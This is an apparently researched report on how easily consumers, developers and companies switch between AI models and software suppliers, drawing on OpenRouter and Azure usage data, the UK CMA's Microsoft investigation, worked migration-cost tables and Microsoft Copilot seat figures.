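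The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had joined a protest, so the percentages describe protesters, not ChatGPT's users in general. In the app-store study, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 5% in the month after GPT-5 came out. If many people left over GPT-4o, newcomers outnumbered them, but GPT-4o's quick return may have stopped some from leaving. Pew found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, and even the smaller share is around ten million people.

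OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a smaller OpenAI model to sort them by theme. Posters' reasons for keeping GPT-4o included what they had built up with it over long use and their view that its successors were inadequate replacements. Like Lai's sample, these posts can show why protesters cared but not how many other users felt the same way.

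Attachment to a model is an unusual switching cost because the provider can destroy it. Only OpenAI could offer GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and no import tool copies a model's manner, so people who liked GPT-4o had a strong reason to stay while it was available. They lost that reason when OpenAI retired it. In a post that Lai reproduces, one user wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." GPT-4o lasted 641 days in ChatGPT from release to retirement, whereas a conversation history can last much longer. Unless providers keep old models running, attachment to a model will probably hold people for a year or two at a time.

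Payment records that run to April 2026 could show whether subscriptions fell after the February retirement, but not why. Claude was growing fast in the same months, and Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests Claude's coding ability and OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense as two different reasons for moving.

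## How easily do developers move between models?

A developer whose program calls Claude through an API can switch it to Gemini by changing a few lines of code, though the program may not work as well afterwards. Take a travel company that uses Claude to read customers' emails, look up their bookings and draft replies. To replace Claude, the company may have to do all of the following.

| Task | What the travel company does | What a routing service changes |
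|---|---|---|
| API call | Changes the address, account key and format of each request | Removes almost all of this work |
| Prompts | Rewrites instructions that it wrote around Claude's habits | Nothing |
| Tests | Runs old emails through the new model and checks the replies | Makes several models easy to try, but somebody still has to judge the replies |
| Tool connections | Checks that the new model looks up bookings correctly, and renews its permissions | Supplies a common format, but models still differ in how well they use tools |
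| Cached context | Pays full price once for the new model to read the company's refund rules | Nothing, and changing model often means paying again |
| Security approval | Finds out where the new supplier processes customers' data and who is liable for a leak | May add another company to approve |
| Committed spending | Uses up or forfeits any spending it has promised Anthropic | Usually nothing |

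Testing tends to be the slow part of switching models, because a new model might write better emails overall and still promise refunds the company doesn't give. Not all of this testing is a switching cost, though, because developers who stay with Claude would also need to test a new version.

Switching models can also have drawbacks that a price list doesn't show. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* found that Qwen split the same history into about 1.4 times as many tokens as DeepSeek, so a per-token price 25% below DeepSeek's would have saved nothing. With a history of 200,000 tokens, Qwen took 71 seconds to start its first answer without a cache, while DeepSeek took 1.5 seconds with one. Most of that gap came from Qwen's slower service, since Qwen still took 41 seconds with a cache.

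### What routing services remove

OpenRouter, the leading routing service, offers many companies' models through one account and one request format (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). It charges a 5.5% fee on the credit that customers buy. Customers can name a fallback model in case their usual one is unavailable, and can let OpenRouter choose, by price or speed, among the companies that host the same model.

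The choice of host matters mostly for open models, which any company with enough computing power can host. Demirer and colleagues found that 14% of hosts took more than five times as long to start answering as the fastest host of the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found differences in reliability and in how much text a host accepts. The statistical test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving one open model, partly because some hosts store the model's numbers less precisely. Customers may not notice such a difference, but a careful developer would have to test the host as well as the model.

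### Early evidence from OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers can change models without rewriting the API call, but they still face nearly all the other switching costs in the table. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected the site's daily usage figures for 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025. Three important models came out in that time, and developers adopted each within weeks.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users without a visible drop in use of any other model.

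Growth could have hidden some losses, as it could in the app-store data on assistants. OpenRouter's traffic rose about fivefold in those three months, or roughly 70% a month, so a rival that would otherwise have kept pace could have lost a fifth of its traffic to Gemini and still grown by more than a third in a month. Only a sudden loss would have shown up as a break in the rival's trend.

Fradkin also found multi-homing within applications. In the programming tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model and Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. This is weak evidence that individual developers switch between models, because each tool has many users. Cline would show a similar mix if half its users used only Claude and the other half used only Gemini.

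Fradkin was puzzled that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had more traffic than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a service where changing models is easy. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and solved 60.4% of the problems in one coding benchmark, while Gemini cost $1.25 and solved 72.9%. Part of the explanation is that Google limited how much developers could use the early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fradkin suggested that qualities benchmarks miss, brand, and coding tools that work better with Claude may also explain the difference.

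### OpenRouter and Azure compared

Demirer and colleagues extended the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and added records from Microsoft Azure, the cloud service where many companies buy OpenAI's models. The Azure records run from July 2023 to June 2025 and show which models each firm used each day, whereas OpenRouter mostly publishes totals for each model. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Fradkin also works at Amazon.

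Traffic on OpenRouter moves quickly between models. The ten leading models of December 2025 had about 60% of traffic, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. But traffic moved less between suppliers than between models. Programmers' favourite model changed from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, so Anthropic kept its lead among programmers until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August.

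Grok gained a very large share within a week, partly because it was free in Roo Code, while use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued its earlier trend. Developers evidently try a new supplier quickly when it is free, and they may keep using the old one too.

Some developers don't even move to their own supplier's next version. Many continued to use Claude 3.7 after Claude 4 came out, and Li and colleagues also found older versions still in use in data from another service. Loyalty to a supplier can't explain this. The old version may be good enough, or developers may not want to repeat their tests. Economists discussed the same pattern at a workshop, and MIT FutureTech's write-up, *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, suggests that experimenting may cost more than it appears to.

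On Azure, more than 75% of firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2023, and slightly over half did two years later. Most firms that used several sent over 90% of their traffic to one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation rather than steady use of different models for different jobs. But firms could switch quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using the two most popular existing models fell immediately and steeply.

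These two sources are biased in opposite directions. People who sign up to a routing service have chosen to keep switching easy, and many of OpenRouter's customers are young companies building applications. They probably change models more readily than most businesses do, so if they stay with an expensive model, other businesses are likely to be at least as reluctant to leave. Azure's customers include more established companies, but almost all the widely used models on Azure in that period were OpenAI's. A bank that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would have counted as using one model. The firms that moved to GPT-4o mostly kept the same supplier and contract.

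Cline's mix of models and an Azure firm's 90% concentration could both come from people who each stick to one model, so the figures don't show that OpenRouter's customers switch more than Azure's. A fair comparison would need OpenRouter's records for individual accounts.

### How strongly do developers respond to price?

Closed models rarely change price, so it is hard to see how their customers would react. Demirer and colleagues looked at open models, comparing hosts of the same model on the same day. They estimated that a 10% price cut by one host raises its traffic by about 11%, a weak response for a supposedly identical product. Hosts might differ in quality, or busy hosts might be able to charge more, which would make high prices seem to reduce traffic less than they do. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which considers price when choosing a host.

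*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, uses weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. It combines 53 models into 20 products, such as one maker's cheaper models, because a product's average price changes as its models and their use change. It uses a nested logit, which extends the standard choice model by allowing products within a group to be closer substitutes than products in different groups. Here the groups are open and closed models.

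By Lisk's estimates, a 10% increase in an open model's price raises use of another leading open product by about 1.3% and use of a leading closed product by less than 0.1%. Substitution is about 15 times stronger within the open and closed groups than between them. Developers seem to choose between open and closed models first and compare prices mainly after that.

The estimate of price sensitivity is less reliable. In Lisk's model, a 10% price rise would cut a product's use by about 7.8%, so the seller's revenue would rise. Lisk suggests that model makers may be charging less than they could to attract developers who will later find it costly to leave, which is the investing strategy from the theory. But the 7.8% figure assumes that as much use takes place outside OpenRouter as on it. Assuming half as much outside use raises the figure to 11%, and assuming twice as much gives meaningless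 results. OpenRouter handles only a tiny part of worldwide use, so there is no obvious right assumption.

Lisk's model also has no term for which AI model a developer used the week before. The gap between open and closed models could come from switching costs, differences in quality, or security rules that exclude Chinese models.

### The case for lasting switching costs

Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (October 2026) that customers buy a working service, of which the model is only one part. When a Chinese company publishes a model as good as Claude, a customer who switches to it still has to replace Anthropic's tools, set up connections and permissions again, and adapt its own tests. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also want a supplier they can hold to a contract. Taboga's main evidence is Nagle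 and Yue's finding that most of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models when much cheaper open ones were available.

Taboga also reports newer figures that weaken the argument, in trillions of tokens a week on OpenRouter.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
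| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' traffic nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, but they captured only 17% of the market's growth. This could have happened because existing customers were locked in and new ones chose cheaper models, or because low prices created new uses that nobody would have paid Claude's price for. Aubakirova and Midha's *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that cheap, fast models did lead people to use AI for far more tasks.

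Some existing customers have left their model provider. Lindy, a startup with over two dozen employees, spent more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In June 2026 it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which its chief executive, Flo Crivello, described as ten times cheaper. According to Quartz (2026), Crivello told CNBC that costs had dropped immediately, and he expected to save millions of dollars within months.

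Taboga uses Lindy to show that a large enough saving can overcome switching costs. The price gap needed depends on how much a company spends, because much of the work of moving is the same however many requests it sends. Suppose a migration costs $250,000 in engineers' time. A company that spends $300,000 a month on Claude would save $270,000 a month with a model at a tenth of the price, and would recover the cost in under a month. A company that spends $3,000 a month would need almost eight years. The smaller company's application is probably simpler to move, but the same price gap could easily justify switching for one company and not the other.

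The timing of Lindy's move is harder to interpret. About 17 months earlier, in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model already cost less than a fifth as much per token as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either DeepSeek's models were not good enough for Lindy's work until 2026, or Lindy put off switching until its bill grew too high.

Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that model costs pushed the gross margin of Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs. It became positive again after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Confidentiality, which matters a great deal to lawyers, can be less of an obstacle to switching than one would expect, because an open model can run on computers that the customer trusts, without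 sending anything to its maker. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has also said it is switching to Chinese models to save money, according to Fortune (2026).

### Or are the expensive models simply better?

Blind tests show that benchmarks miss things people care about. On the website LMArena, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, so neither habit nor brand can affect the vote. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that people's votes depended on tone, readability and layout as well as on measured ability. Models with high coding scores did better on coding requests but worse on writing requests.

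However, style seems to matter least in programming, where Claude's persistence was most puzzling. Caoui estimates that greater intelligence accounted for 71% of the improvement in models for coding between 2024 and 2025, compared with 61% for the average user. A vote on one answer also doesn't measure whether a model can finish an hour of programming without going wrong, and developers may be paying Anthropic for that reliability. Aubakirova and Midha point out that a few dollars of API calls is little to pay for code that saves a developer an hour.

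Prices per token can also exaggerate what a switch would save. Kimi K3's listed output price was half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less, mainly because it used so many tokens. Kimi K3 also generated text at less than half the speed. Some of the savings that OpenRouter's users seemed to pass up may therefore not have existed.

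Developers tend to stay with a model once it works for their task, a habit the venture firm a16z also describes. This fits the quality explanation, but it could also reflect switching costs. A developer who found the right model in March may not test an equally good and cheaper one in September.

For the startups that use OpenRouter, quality probably explains more of the persistence than switching costs do. They adopted new models within weeks, and some with large bills completely stopped using their main supplier. Switching costs may still matter a good deal for small applications and for older versions that work well enough. The evidence on large companies is much weaker because the Azure records can't show a firm leaving for a model maker whose models Azure didn't offer. OpenRouter could test the two explanations by comparing how often new and established accounts choose Claude for the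 same kind of work.

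## What ties a company to its AI and software suppliers?

The startups that dropped an expensive model within weeks probably bought little else from its maker. An ordinary company of 1,000 people gets its AI along with email, file storage, sign-in and security, and much of what ties it to those suppliers predates generative AI.

### The office suite

Documents are a smaller obstacle to switching than they seem. Google's Docs and Sheets can open Word and Excel files, so a company that moves to Google Workspace keeps its archive. But it may lose what staff have built inside the files. For example, Google Sheets does not run Excel macros, which are small programs stored in a spreadsheet. If an insurer prices its policies with a workbook that a former employee wrote, someone has to work out what the workbook does before rewriting it.

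Retraining staff also takes longer for some programs than for others. Most people can learn another mail program in a morning, and many already use Gmail at home. An accountant who has worked in Excel for fifteen years may be slower in another spreadsheet program for months.

Security systems are harder to replace. In many companies that use Microsoft's software, Entra checks who is signing in and Intune checks that their laptop is safe. Other software, such as the payroll system, often relies on Entra too. A company that moved its mail and documents to Google but kept Entra would still depend on Microsoft. If it replaced Entra as well, it would have to change how staff sign in to that other software. Most organisations that use Microsoft's productivity software probably face this choice. The CMA gives the same range, 20 to 30 million, for UK users of that software and of Microsoft's main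 security suite, so there are at least two security users for every three productivity users.

Contracts also tie a company to its supplier, but only until they expire. A company one year into a three-year Microsoft Enterprise Agreement, for example, may owe two more years of fees. Discounts create a longer-lasting tie, because Microsoft charges less to customers that buy a range of its software, and even less to the largest customers.

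People outside a company can also tie it to its software. A law firm's clients send contracts in Word with tracked changes and expect to get them back that way, so training the firm's own staff to use another program wouldn't remove this tie. Software makers also write add-ons for the suite that most companies use, which gives other companies a reason to choose it.

These ties don't affect all organisations equally. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) reports that more than a million UK businesses and public bodies use the products in the CMA's investigation. With 20 to 30 million users, that averages fewer than 30 people per organisation. A dental practice with 12 staff is unlikely to have an Enterprise Agreement or an old workbook that nobody understands, so habit and compatibility with others matter more to it.

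### How good is the CMA's evidence?

The CMA estimates from Microsoft's records and accounts that the company consistently earned substantial profits from business software between the 2021 and 2025 financial years, with very high margins in the division that includes Office. The CMA sees this as a sign that customers have limited ability to negotiate lower prices. That is plausible, but supplying software to one more user costs very little, so a seller with a better product could have high margins even if its customers were not locked in.

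Market shares have a similar weakness, since they don't show how much a customer would lose by leaving. Macfarlanes expects the CMA to give them significant weight, along with switching costs. Microsoft has held its largest shares for so long that customer preference alone is unlikely to explain them.

The CMA's statements about switching in its May notice are weaker than they sound, because it needed only reasonable grounds to open an investigation and took several of the points from the European Commission's Teams case. The Commission had provisionally concluded that customers were locked in by the cost of retraining staff and deploying new software, and by worry that rival products would not work well with Microsoft's other products. It also thought that buyers sought out Microsoft's products and often did not consider competing offers. Microsoft disputes those conclusions, and the CMA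 says it takes this into account in weighing them.

The Commission's last point is about inattention, so lower migration costs would not help a purchasing manager who never asks Google for a quote.

In October, after gathering evidence for five months, the CMA issued a proposed decision that attributed Microsoft's strength to "the barriers customers face when switching" (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). The CMA must still consider responses before it makes a final decision.

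In its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), the CMA said it would carry out customer research alongside the data on shares and profits. In *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), the CMA says it appointed an agency, Jigsaw Research, to study how Microsoft's UK customers decide what to buy, which alternatives they have and whether they could switch to them. Because the research is qualitative, it can identify obstacles that price lists don't show, such as an auditor who insists on a certain security certificate, but it can't establish how many customers each obstacle stops.

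Claims from interested parties need the most caution, including Microsoft's account of vigorous competition and, equally, its rivals' claims that customers are trapped. Customers also responded, including a parish council that Adshead (2026) highlights in *The £1,100 lock-in*. Customers know their own costs best, but those with a grievance are more likely to respond.

Records of what companies did when their agreements ended would be stronger evidence than any of this, especially if Microsoft had raised its prices for some of them but not others. The CMA has the power to demand such records.

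### The newer ties around AI

Suppose the insurer also builds a claims agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a series of steps. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the policy, checks the insurer's rules and proposes a payment. Payments over £500 need staff approval. Each part ties the insurer to its supplier in a different way, and open standards help with only some of these ties.

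The best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024. It gives AI assistants a common way to find and use outside tools. For example, a small program called a server can provide access to the policy database, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use it. Without a standard, the insurer might need one connection for Claude and another for ChatGPT.

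| Tie | What the insurer would have to redo | What MCP changes |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | The links to its databases and mail | Most of the work, since one server can serve several assistants |
| Permissions | Rules on what the assistant may read and do | Little, since somebody still has to decide them for the new supplier |
| Document index | A searchable copy of its documents, arranged for the assistant | The new assistant can reach the documents, but may have to index them again |
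| Stored memory | Notes the assistant has built up about staff and projects | Nothing by itself |
| Custom skills and tests | Written instructions, and the cases used to check the answers | Nothing, though text is easy to copy |
| Agents in workflows | Approval steps, handling of errors, and staff's sense of when to trust it | Only the links to other programs |
| Committed spending | Unused credit and lost discounts | Nothing |

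A company's tests can make it easier or harder to change suppliers. The insurer owns its 500 old claims with the correct payments, and testing Gemini on them is the quickest way to find out whether it could replace Claude. Tests make switching harder when they check for one model's habits, such as the exact wording of its refusals. A company can switch more cheaply if its tests describe a good answer rather than Claude's usual answer.

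Staff knowledge of the agent is harder to move. After a year, staff know that it misreads handwritten receipts but is reliable on windscreens. A new model will make different mistakes, which they will have to find.

The supplier that holds a company's data also keeps some control over a standard connection to it. Microsoft now offers MCP servers for Dynamics 365, its sales and accounting software, and according to Directions on Microsoft's *Business Applications* they provide standardised access. That should make it easier to use Claude with records kept in Dynamics. But the company that runs a server can choose which functions to offer through it and on what terms, and a rival assistant gets only what that company allows. The standard also does not make Dynamics itself easier to leave, and might make it harder, because a customer can use the AI it prefers without moving its records.

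### Why AI companies may want customers to find leaving hard

Few of these ties arise when a company just sends text to a model and pays for the answer. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, a fellow at Princeton and the think tank New America, argue in *Up the Stack* that this is why AI companies will stop relying on such sales. Their argument begins with Bertrand competition, which drives prices down to marginal cost.

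They think selling a model's output meets the conditions for this unusually well. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier with models that behave alike, and cheaper open models are good enough for a growing share of work. Rivals spend similar amounts to reach a given quality, because knowledge spreads quickly. No seller has the kind of local monopoly that railways had, since anybody can buy from anywhere. Prices can change at any time, and competition from weaker models makes collusion unlikely. Switching costs are minimal, because routing services remove most of the work of changing an API.

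If the price does fall to marginal cost, nothing is left to pay for training and data centres. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years, at a net margin of 5%, would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of world output. Their estimate looks too pessimistic, though, because net margin is normally calculated after subtracting depreciation on the chips and buildings. If that is the case here, the companies recover much of the investment before any profit is counted, and they need far less revenue.

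Narayanan and Kapur also draw on history. Airlines typically earn net margins of 2% to 4%, and many builders of railways and telephone networks went bankrupt while other industries prospered by using what they had built. Enterprise software, by contrast, has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because switching costs are high. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation, rather than competition, kept railway, electricity and telephone companies from profiting. If Kshirsagar is right, this history is weaker evidence about unregulated AI companies.

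They see only two ways out. One AI company could pull so far ahead that it has no real rivals, which they consider unlikely. Otherwise, AI companies have to sell something beyond the model: finished products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, assistants that know a customer's documents, engineers who redesign the customer's work, and eventually "digital workers" that join its teams. Their early example of a digital worker is Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026. An agent that sits in every team learns how the company works, and unless somebody has made that knowledge portable, the agent becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". They expect customers to resist digital workers more than any of the other offerings.

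The weakest premises are that models are similar and that switching costs are minimal. Claude's lead on OpenRouter over a cheaper Gemini model suggests that Anthropic was not selling a pure commodity. The conclusion also concerns a distant future in which the race to train better models has slowed. Until then, a company can earn a good margin from each short lead. But the argument requires only that selling model output becomes a worse business than selling products, and the steep fall in quality-adjusted prices makes that quite likely.

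Whether the products will really hold customers is a separate matter, and Narayanan and Kapur have doubts about nearly every mechanism they describe.

A supplier can keep a customer through the memory, document indexes, skills and workflows it accumulates. But older suppliers such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP hold much of the valuable data, out of the AI companies' reach. The AI companies could try to control the layer in which agents coordinate work across those systems. If open standards keep that layer thin, the value may go to the customers and the firms that install the agents.

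A platform can also hold customers because outside developers build software for it, as they did for Windows. AI companies have not managed this. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT failed, and Narayanan and Kapur judge Claude's plugins too thin to matter. Training models on customers' data would have a stronger effect, because each customer would improve the product for the next. Most companies have refused to allow it, but a supplier would need only one willing customer in each industry to begin.

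Multi-year agreements, spending commitments and prepaid credit tie customers to a supplier immediately, and AI companies already use some of them. But experienced purchasing departments will ask for exit rights before signing, and competition authorities can examine the contracts. Microsoft and Google have a more durable advantage because they can add an assistant to software that the customer already pays for and is about to renew, which OpenAI and Anthropic cannot do.

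The behavioural ties are the least understood. Staff may lose the ability to work without AI, or learn to direct one supplier's agent well but not another's. More speculatively, Narayanan and Kapur suggest that a company can't easily judge the quality of strategic advice or a written report, even afterwards, so it relies on reputation, as it does when it hires lawyers. A cheaper rival would then gain little by matching the supplier's quality, even if there were no switching costs. This would be a search problem rather than a switching cost, and better tests of quality would ease it.

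A supplier might charge for results instead of tokens, for example a fee for each customer complaint its agent resolves. This would let it profit from customers who are already locked in, but wouldn't itself lock them in. Charging this way is also hard because customers would put several complaints into one ticket and suppliers would close tickets without solving the problem.

### Alliances between cloud companies and AI labs

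Kshirsagar and Chen look for lock-in in the alliances between cloud companies and AI labs. *Up the Stack* describes this as a slightly different diagnosis, but it changes which supplier a company should worry about. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) sets out the reasoning. The three groups are Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google with its own models.

AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, according to the paper, but their owners spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. A £300,000 machine that lasts three years really costs £100,000 a year, but spreading the cost over six years reduces the reported figure to £50,000. If the machine earns £80,000 a year, ignoring electricity costs, its owner reports a £30,000 annual profit while actually losing £20,000.

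The paper calls the difference a capital subsidy and expects the alliances to use it in two stages. For about three years they sell cheaply and become embedded in companies' operations. By the time the accounts show the full cost, customers would have to give up months of engineering work, security certificates, trained staff and multi-year contracts to switch. These stages match the investing and harvesting in the older theory, but the accounts make the investing look free. A later crash would not help new rivals much, because three-year-old chips are worth little. When telephone companies failed in 2001, by contrast, others could buy their cables cheaply and use them for decades.

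Accounting rules do not create cash, so the subsidy works only if investors judge these companies by reported profit and overlook their spending on replacement chips. Some investors surely take that spending into account. The paper's view that lasting lock-in is most likely also rests on the expectation that models will stop improving much. Models have kept improving quickly since October 2025, and each large improvement gives customers a new reason to consider leaving.

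The comparison with Google is less helpful than it looks. The paper argues that if people stayed with a search engine they could change in one click, companies facing months of work to switch will be even more locked in. But in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people stayed with Google because of inattention and mistaken beliefs, not because switching took effort. A purchasing department that has to sign a new contract every three years has more occasion to reconsider its supplier, even if it doesn't always do so.

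The alliances are not exclusive either. By April 2026, Directions on Microsoft was describing a version of Researcher, a Copilot tool, that combines models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's customers got a second lab's model without having to do anything, and they remained Microsoft's customers. This suggests that customers are tied much more closely to the cloud company in an alliance than to the AI lab.

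### A migration bill for 1,000 people

This example compares the costs of two moves that people often discuss together. A company of 1,000 people either replaces its whole office suite or keeps the suite and replaces only a separate AI assistant. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works. An hour of staff time costs £40 and a day of an IT specialist's time costs £600. The suite costs £30 per person per month and the assistant £25. Everyone has both, and the rival products are equally good.

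| Cost | Replacing the suite | Replacing only the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent relearning | 12 hours each: £480,000 | 2 hours each: £80,000 |
| Rebuilding what staff have made | 150 workbooks with macros, 2 days each: £180,000 | 60 custom skills, 2 days each: £72,000 |
| Rebuilding and testing agents | None affected: £0 | 5 agents, 30 days each: £90,000 |
| Connections to other software | 20 systems, 8 days each: £96,000 | 10 systems, 4 days each: £24,000 |
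| Security and approval | 250 days: £150,000 | 30 days: £18,000 |
| Moving mail and files | 200 days: £120,000 | Nothing to move: £0 |
| Overlapping contracts | 4 months of paying for both: £120,000 | 4 months of paying for both: £100,000 |
| Compatibility with clients | 100 people keep the old suite for 3 years: £108,000 | Not affected: £0 |
| **Total** | **£1,254,000** | **£384,000** |

The suite costs £360,000 a year, so switching to a rival that charged 20% less would save the company £72,000 a year and take more than 17 years to pay back. Even a free suite would take about three and a half years. The largest item, staff time, is also the least certain. If people needed 4 hours instead of 12, the total would fall to £934,000, and the cheaper suite would still take 13 years to pay back. If the company has to replace its old macros anyway for security reasons, that £180,000 is not part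 of the switching cost.

A cheaper assistant gives the company little reason to switch either, since it would save £60,000 a year and the move costs £384,000. A better one could justify the move. If it saved each employee one more hour a month than the old assistant, it would be worth £480,000 a year and would pay for the move in under ten months. But if the old supplier caught up after six months, the gain would be only £240,000, less than the £284,000 that the move would cost even if the company waited for its contract to end. Frequent changes in which model is best can therefore keep a company with its current supplier, even though every supplier is competing hard for its business.

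The company would also have to notice the extra hour. Few companies measure how long their staff take to write a report.

### Does using several suppliers mean a company can leave any of them?

In a 2025 survey by Asoni and co-authors, businesses reported using several AI providers. This is evidence against the kind of lock-in where one supplier can shut out the rest, but much weaker evidence that a company could give up any particular supplier.

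The number of AI suppliers a company uses doesn't show how easily it could leave any of them. An insurer might use Copilot for office work, Claude for programming and ChatGPT for marketing, and a survey would count three suppliers. But if its programmers have built everything around Claude and its marketing staff have all their material in ChatGPT, it depends on a single supplier for each job. Another insurer might send every claim to whichever of two models is cheaper that day, so it has fewer suppliers but can switch much more easily. A third might have Copilot only because its licences include Copilot Chat, and hardly use it.

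Most of the Azure customers that used several models still sent nearly all their traffic to one. Azure's records would miss any Claude use that a company bought elsewhere, but the survey by Asoni and co-authors could pick it up. Neither source shows what happened when a supplier raised its price or a contract came up for renewal. The better-documented cases of companies leaving a supplier, such as Lindy leaving Anthropic, involve startups with very large bills for model use.

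Having a second supplier makes leaving cheaper. Suppose all 1,000 employees already use both assistants, and the company has approved the second one and connected it to its systems. The company would then avoid £80,000 of relearning, £24,000 of connections and £18,000 of approval, about a third of the migration bill. The other £262,000, for skills, agents and the contract, would remain because those are tied to the assistant that does the work.

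A second supplier is more useful for new work than for existing work. A company with two approved assistants can build its next agent on either without any switching cost, and can point this out when the first supplier's contract comes up for renewal. OpenRouter's growth in the first half of 2026, most of which went to companies other than the four big closed-model ones, is consistent with this. Suppliers that want to keep growing therefore have to compete even for customers who can't easily leave. This competition protects customers from higher prices on existing work only if the supplier charges the same price for old and new work, and in a negotiated contract it doesn't have to.

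## What do seat numbers say about lock-in?

A company that would find it hard to leave Microsoft 365 can still decline to buy its paid AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft has published enough to estimate how often this happens. Copilot went on sale to businesses in November 2023 at $30 per user per month (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*).

In January 2026, Microsoft announced its first count of Copilot seats, 15 million (Microsoft, 2026). It had just over 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats, so its seat conversion rate was about 3.3%.

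| Results announced | Paid Copilot seats | Commercial Microsoft 365 seats | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | over 450 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | over 20 million | over 450 million | about 4.4% |
| July 2026 | over 30 million | between 450 and 470 million | 6.4% to 6.7% |
| October 2026 | no new count | 470 million | unknown |

*Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) gives the latest base. If Copilot still had 30 million seats in October, the rate was 6.4%. If it had added another 10 million, as it did between April and July, the rate was 8.5%. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) notes that Microsoft talked about revenue and momentum instead of seat numbers. Growth may have slowed, but Microsoft is also starting to charge for some Copilot work by use, which makes seat numbers a poorer guide to its sales.

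### Which customers belong in the base?

The 450 million seats are an odd base for Copilot's conversion rate because they include frontline workers, such as shop and hospital staff, who are on cheaper plans and may have little use for an assistant that helps with documents and meetings. In July, Microsoft (2026) attributed most of its seat growth to those plans and to small and medium businesses. If 150 million of the seats belonged to people with no use for Copilot, January's rate among the rest would have been 5%. Microsoft doesn't publish how many seats belong to people who would find Copilot useful, so outsiders can't calculate this rate accurately. Growth in frontline seats also lowers the conversion rate, even if no office worker decides against Copilot.

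The 3.3% is 15 million divided by all 450 million seats, including those of people who have never opened Copilot Chat, the limited free version. Briefly's *Microsoft reveals just 3.3% of Copilot Chat users pay for it* wrongly presents it as the share of Copilot Chat users who pay. TechRadar's *Barely any Microsoft 365 users are actually paying for Copilot* makes a related mistake by calling the seats "450 million free users", when companies pay for every one of them.

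Foley reports that Microsoft has said only that "multiples more" people use Copilot Chat without a paid licence than with one. If that meant four times as many, 60 million people used the free version and 15 million had the paid one, so 20% of the 75 million total had paid licences. If it meant ten times as many, the share was 9%. The press claim would be right only if every seat without a paid licence belonged to an active Copilot Chat user. Free users therefore probably converted at several times the reported rate, although some of the 15 million bought Copilot without ever trying the free version.

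Conversion could also be measured by company. The law firm with 400 Microsoft 365 seats and 60 Copilot seats has a conversion rate of 15% by seat, but counts as one converted company. Microsoft reports that the number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats rose more than sevenfold in the year to July, but doesn't give the number. Counting companies shows how many have bought Copilot, while counting seats shows how widely they have deployed it. If every company bought Copilot for 5% of its staff, all companies would have converted, but 95% of staff would still have no Copilot seat.

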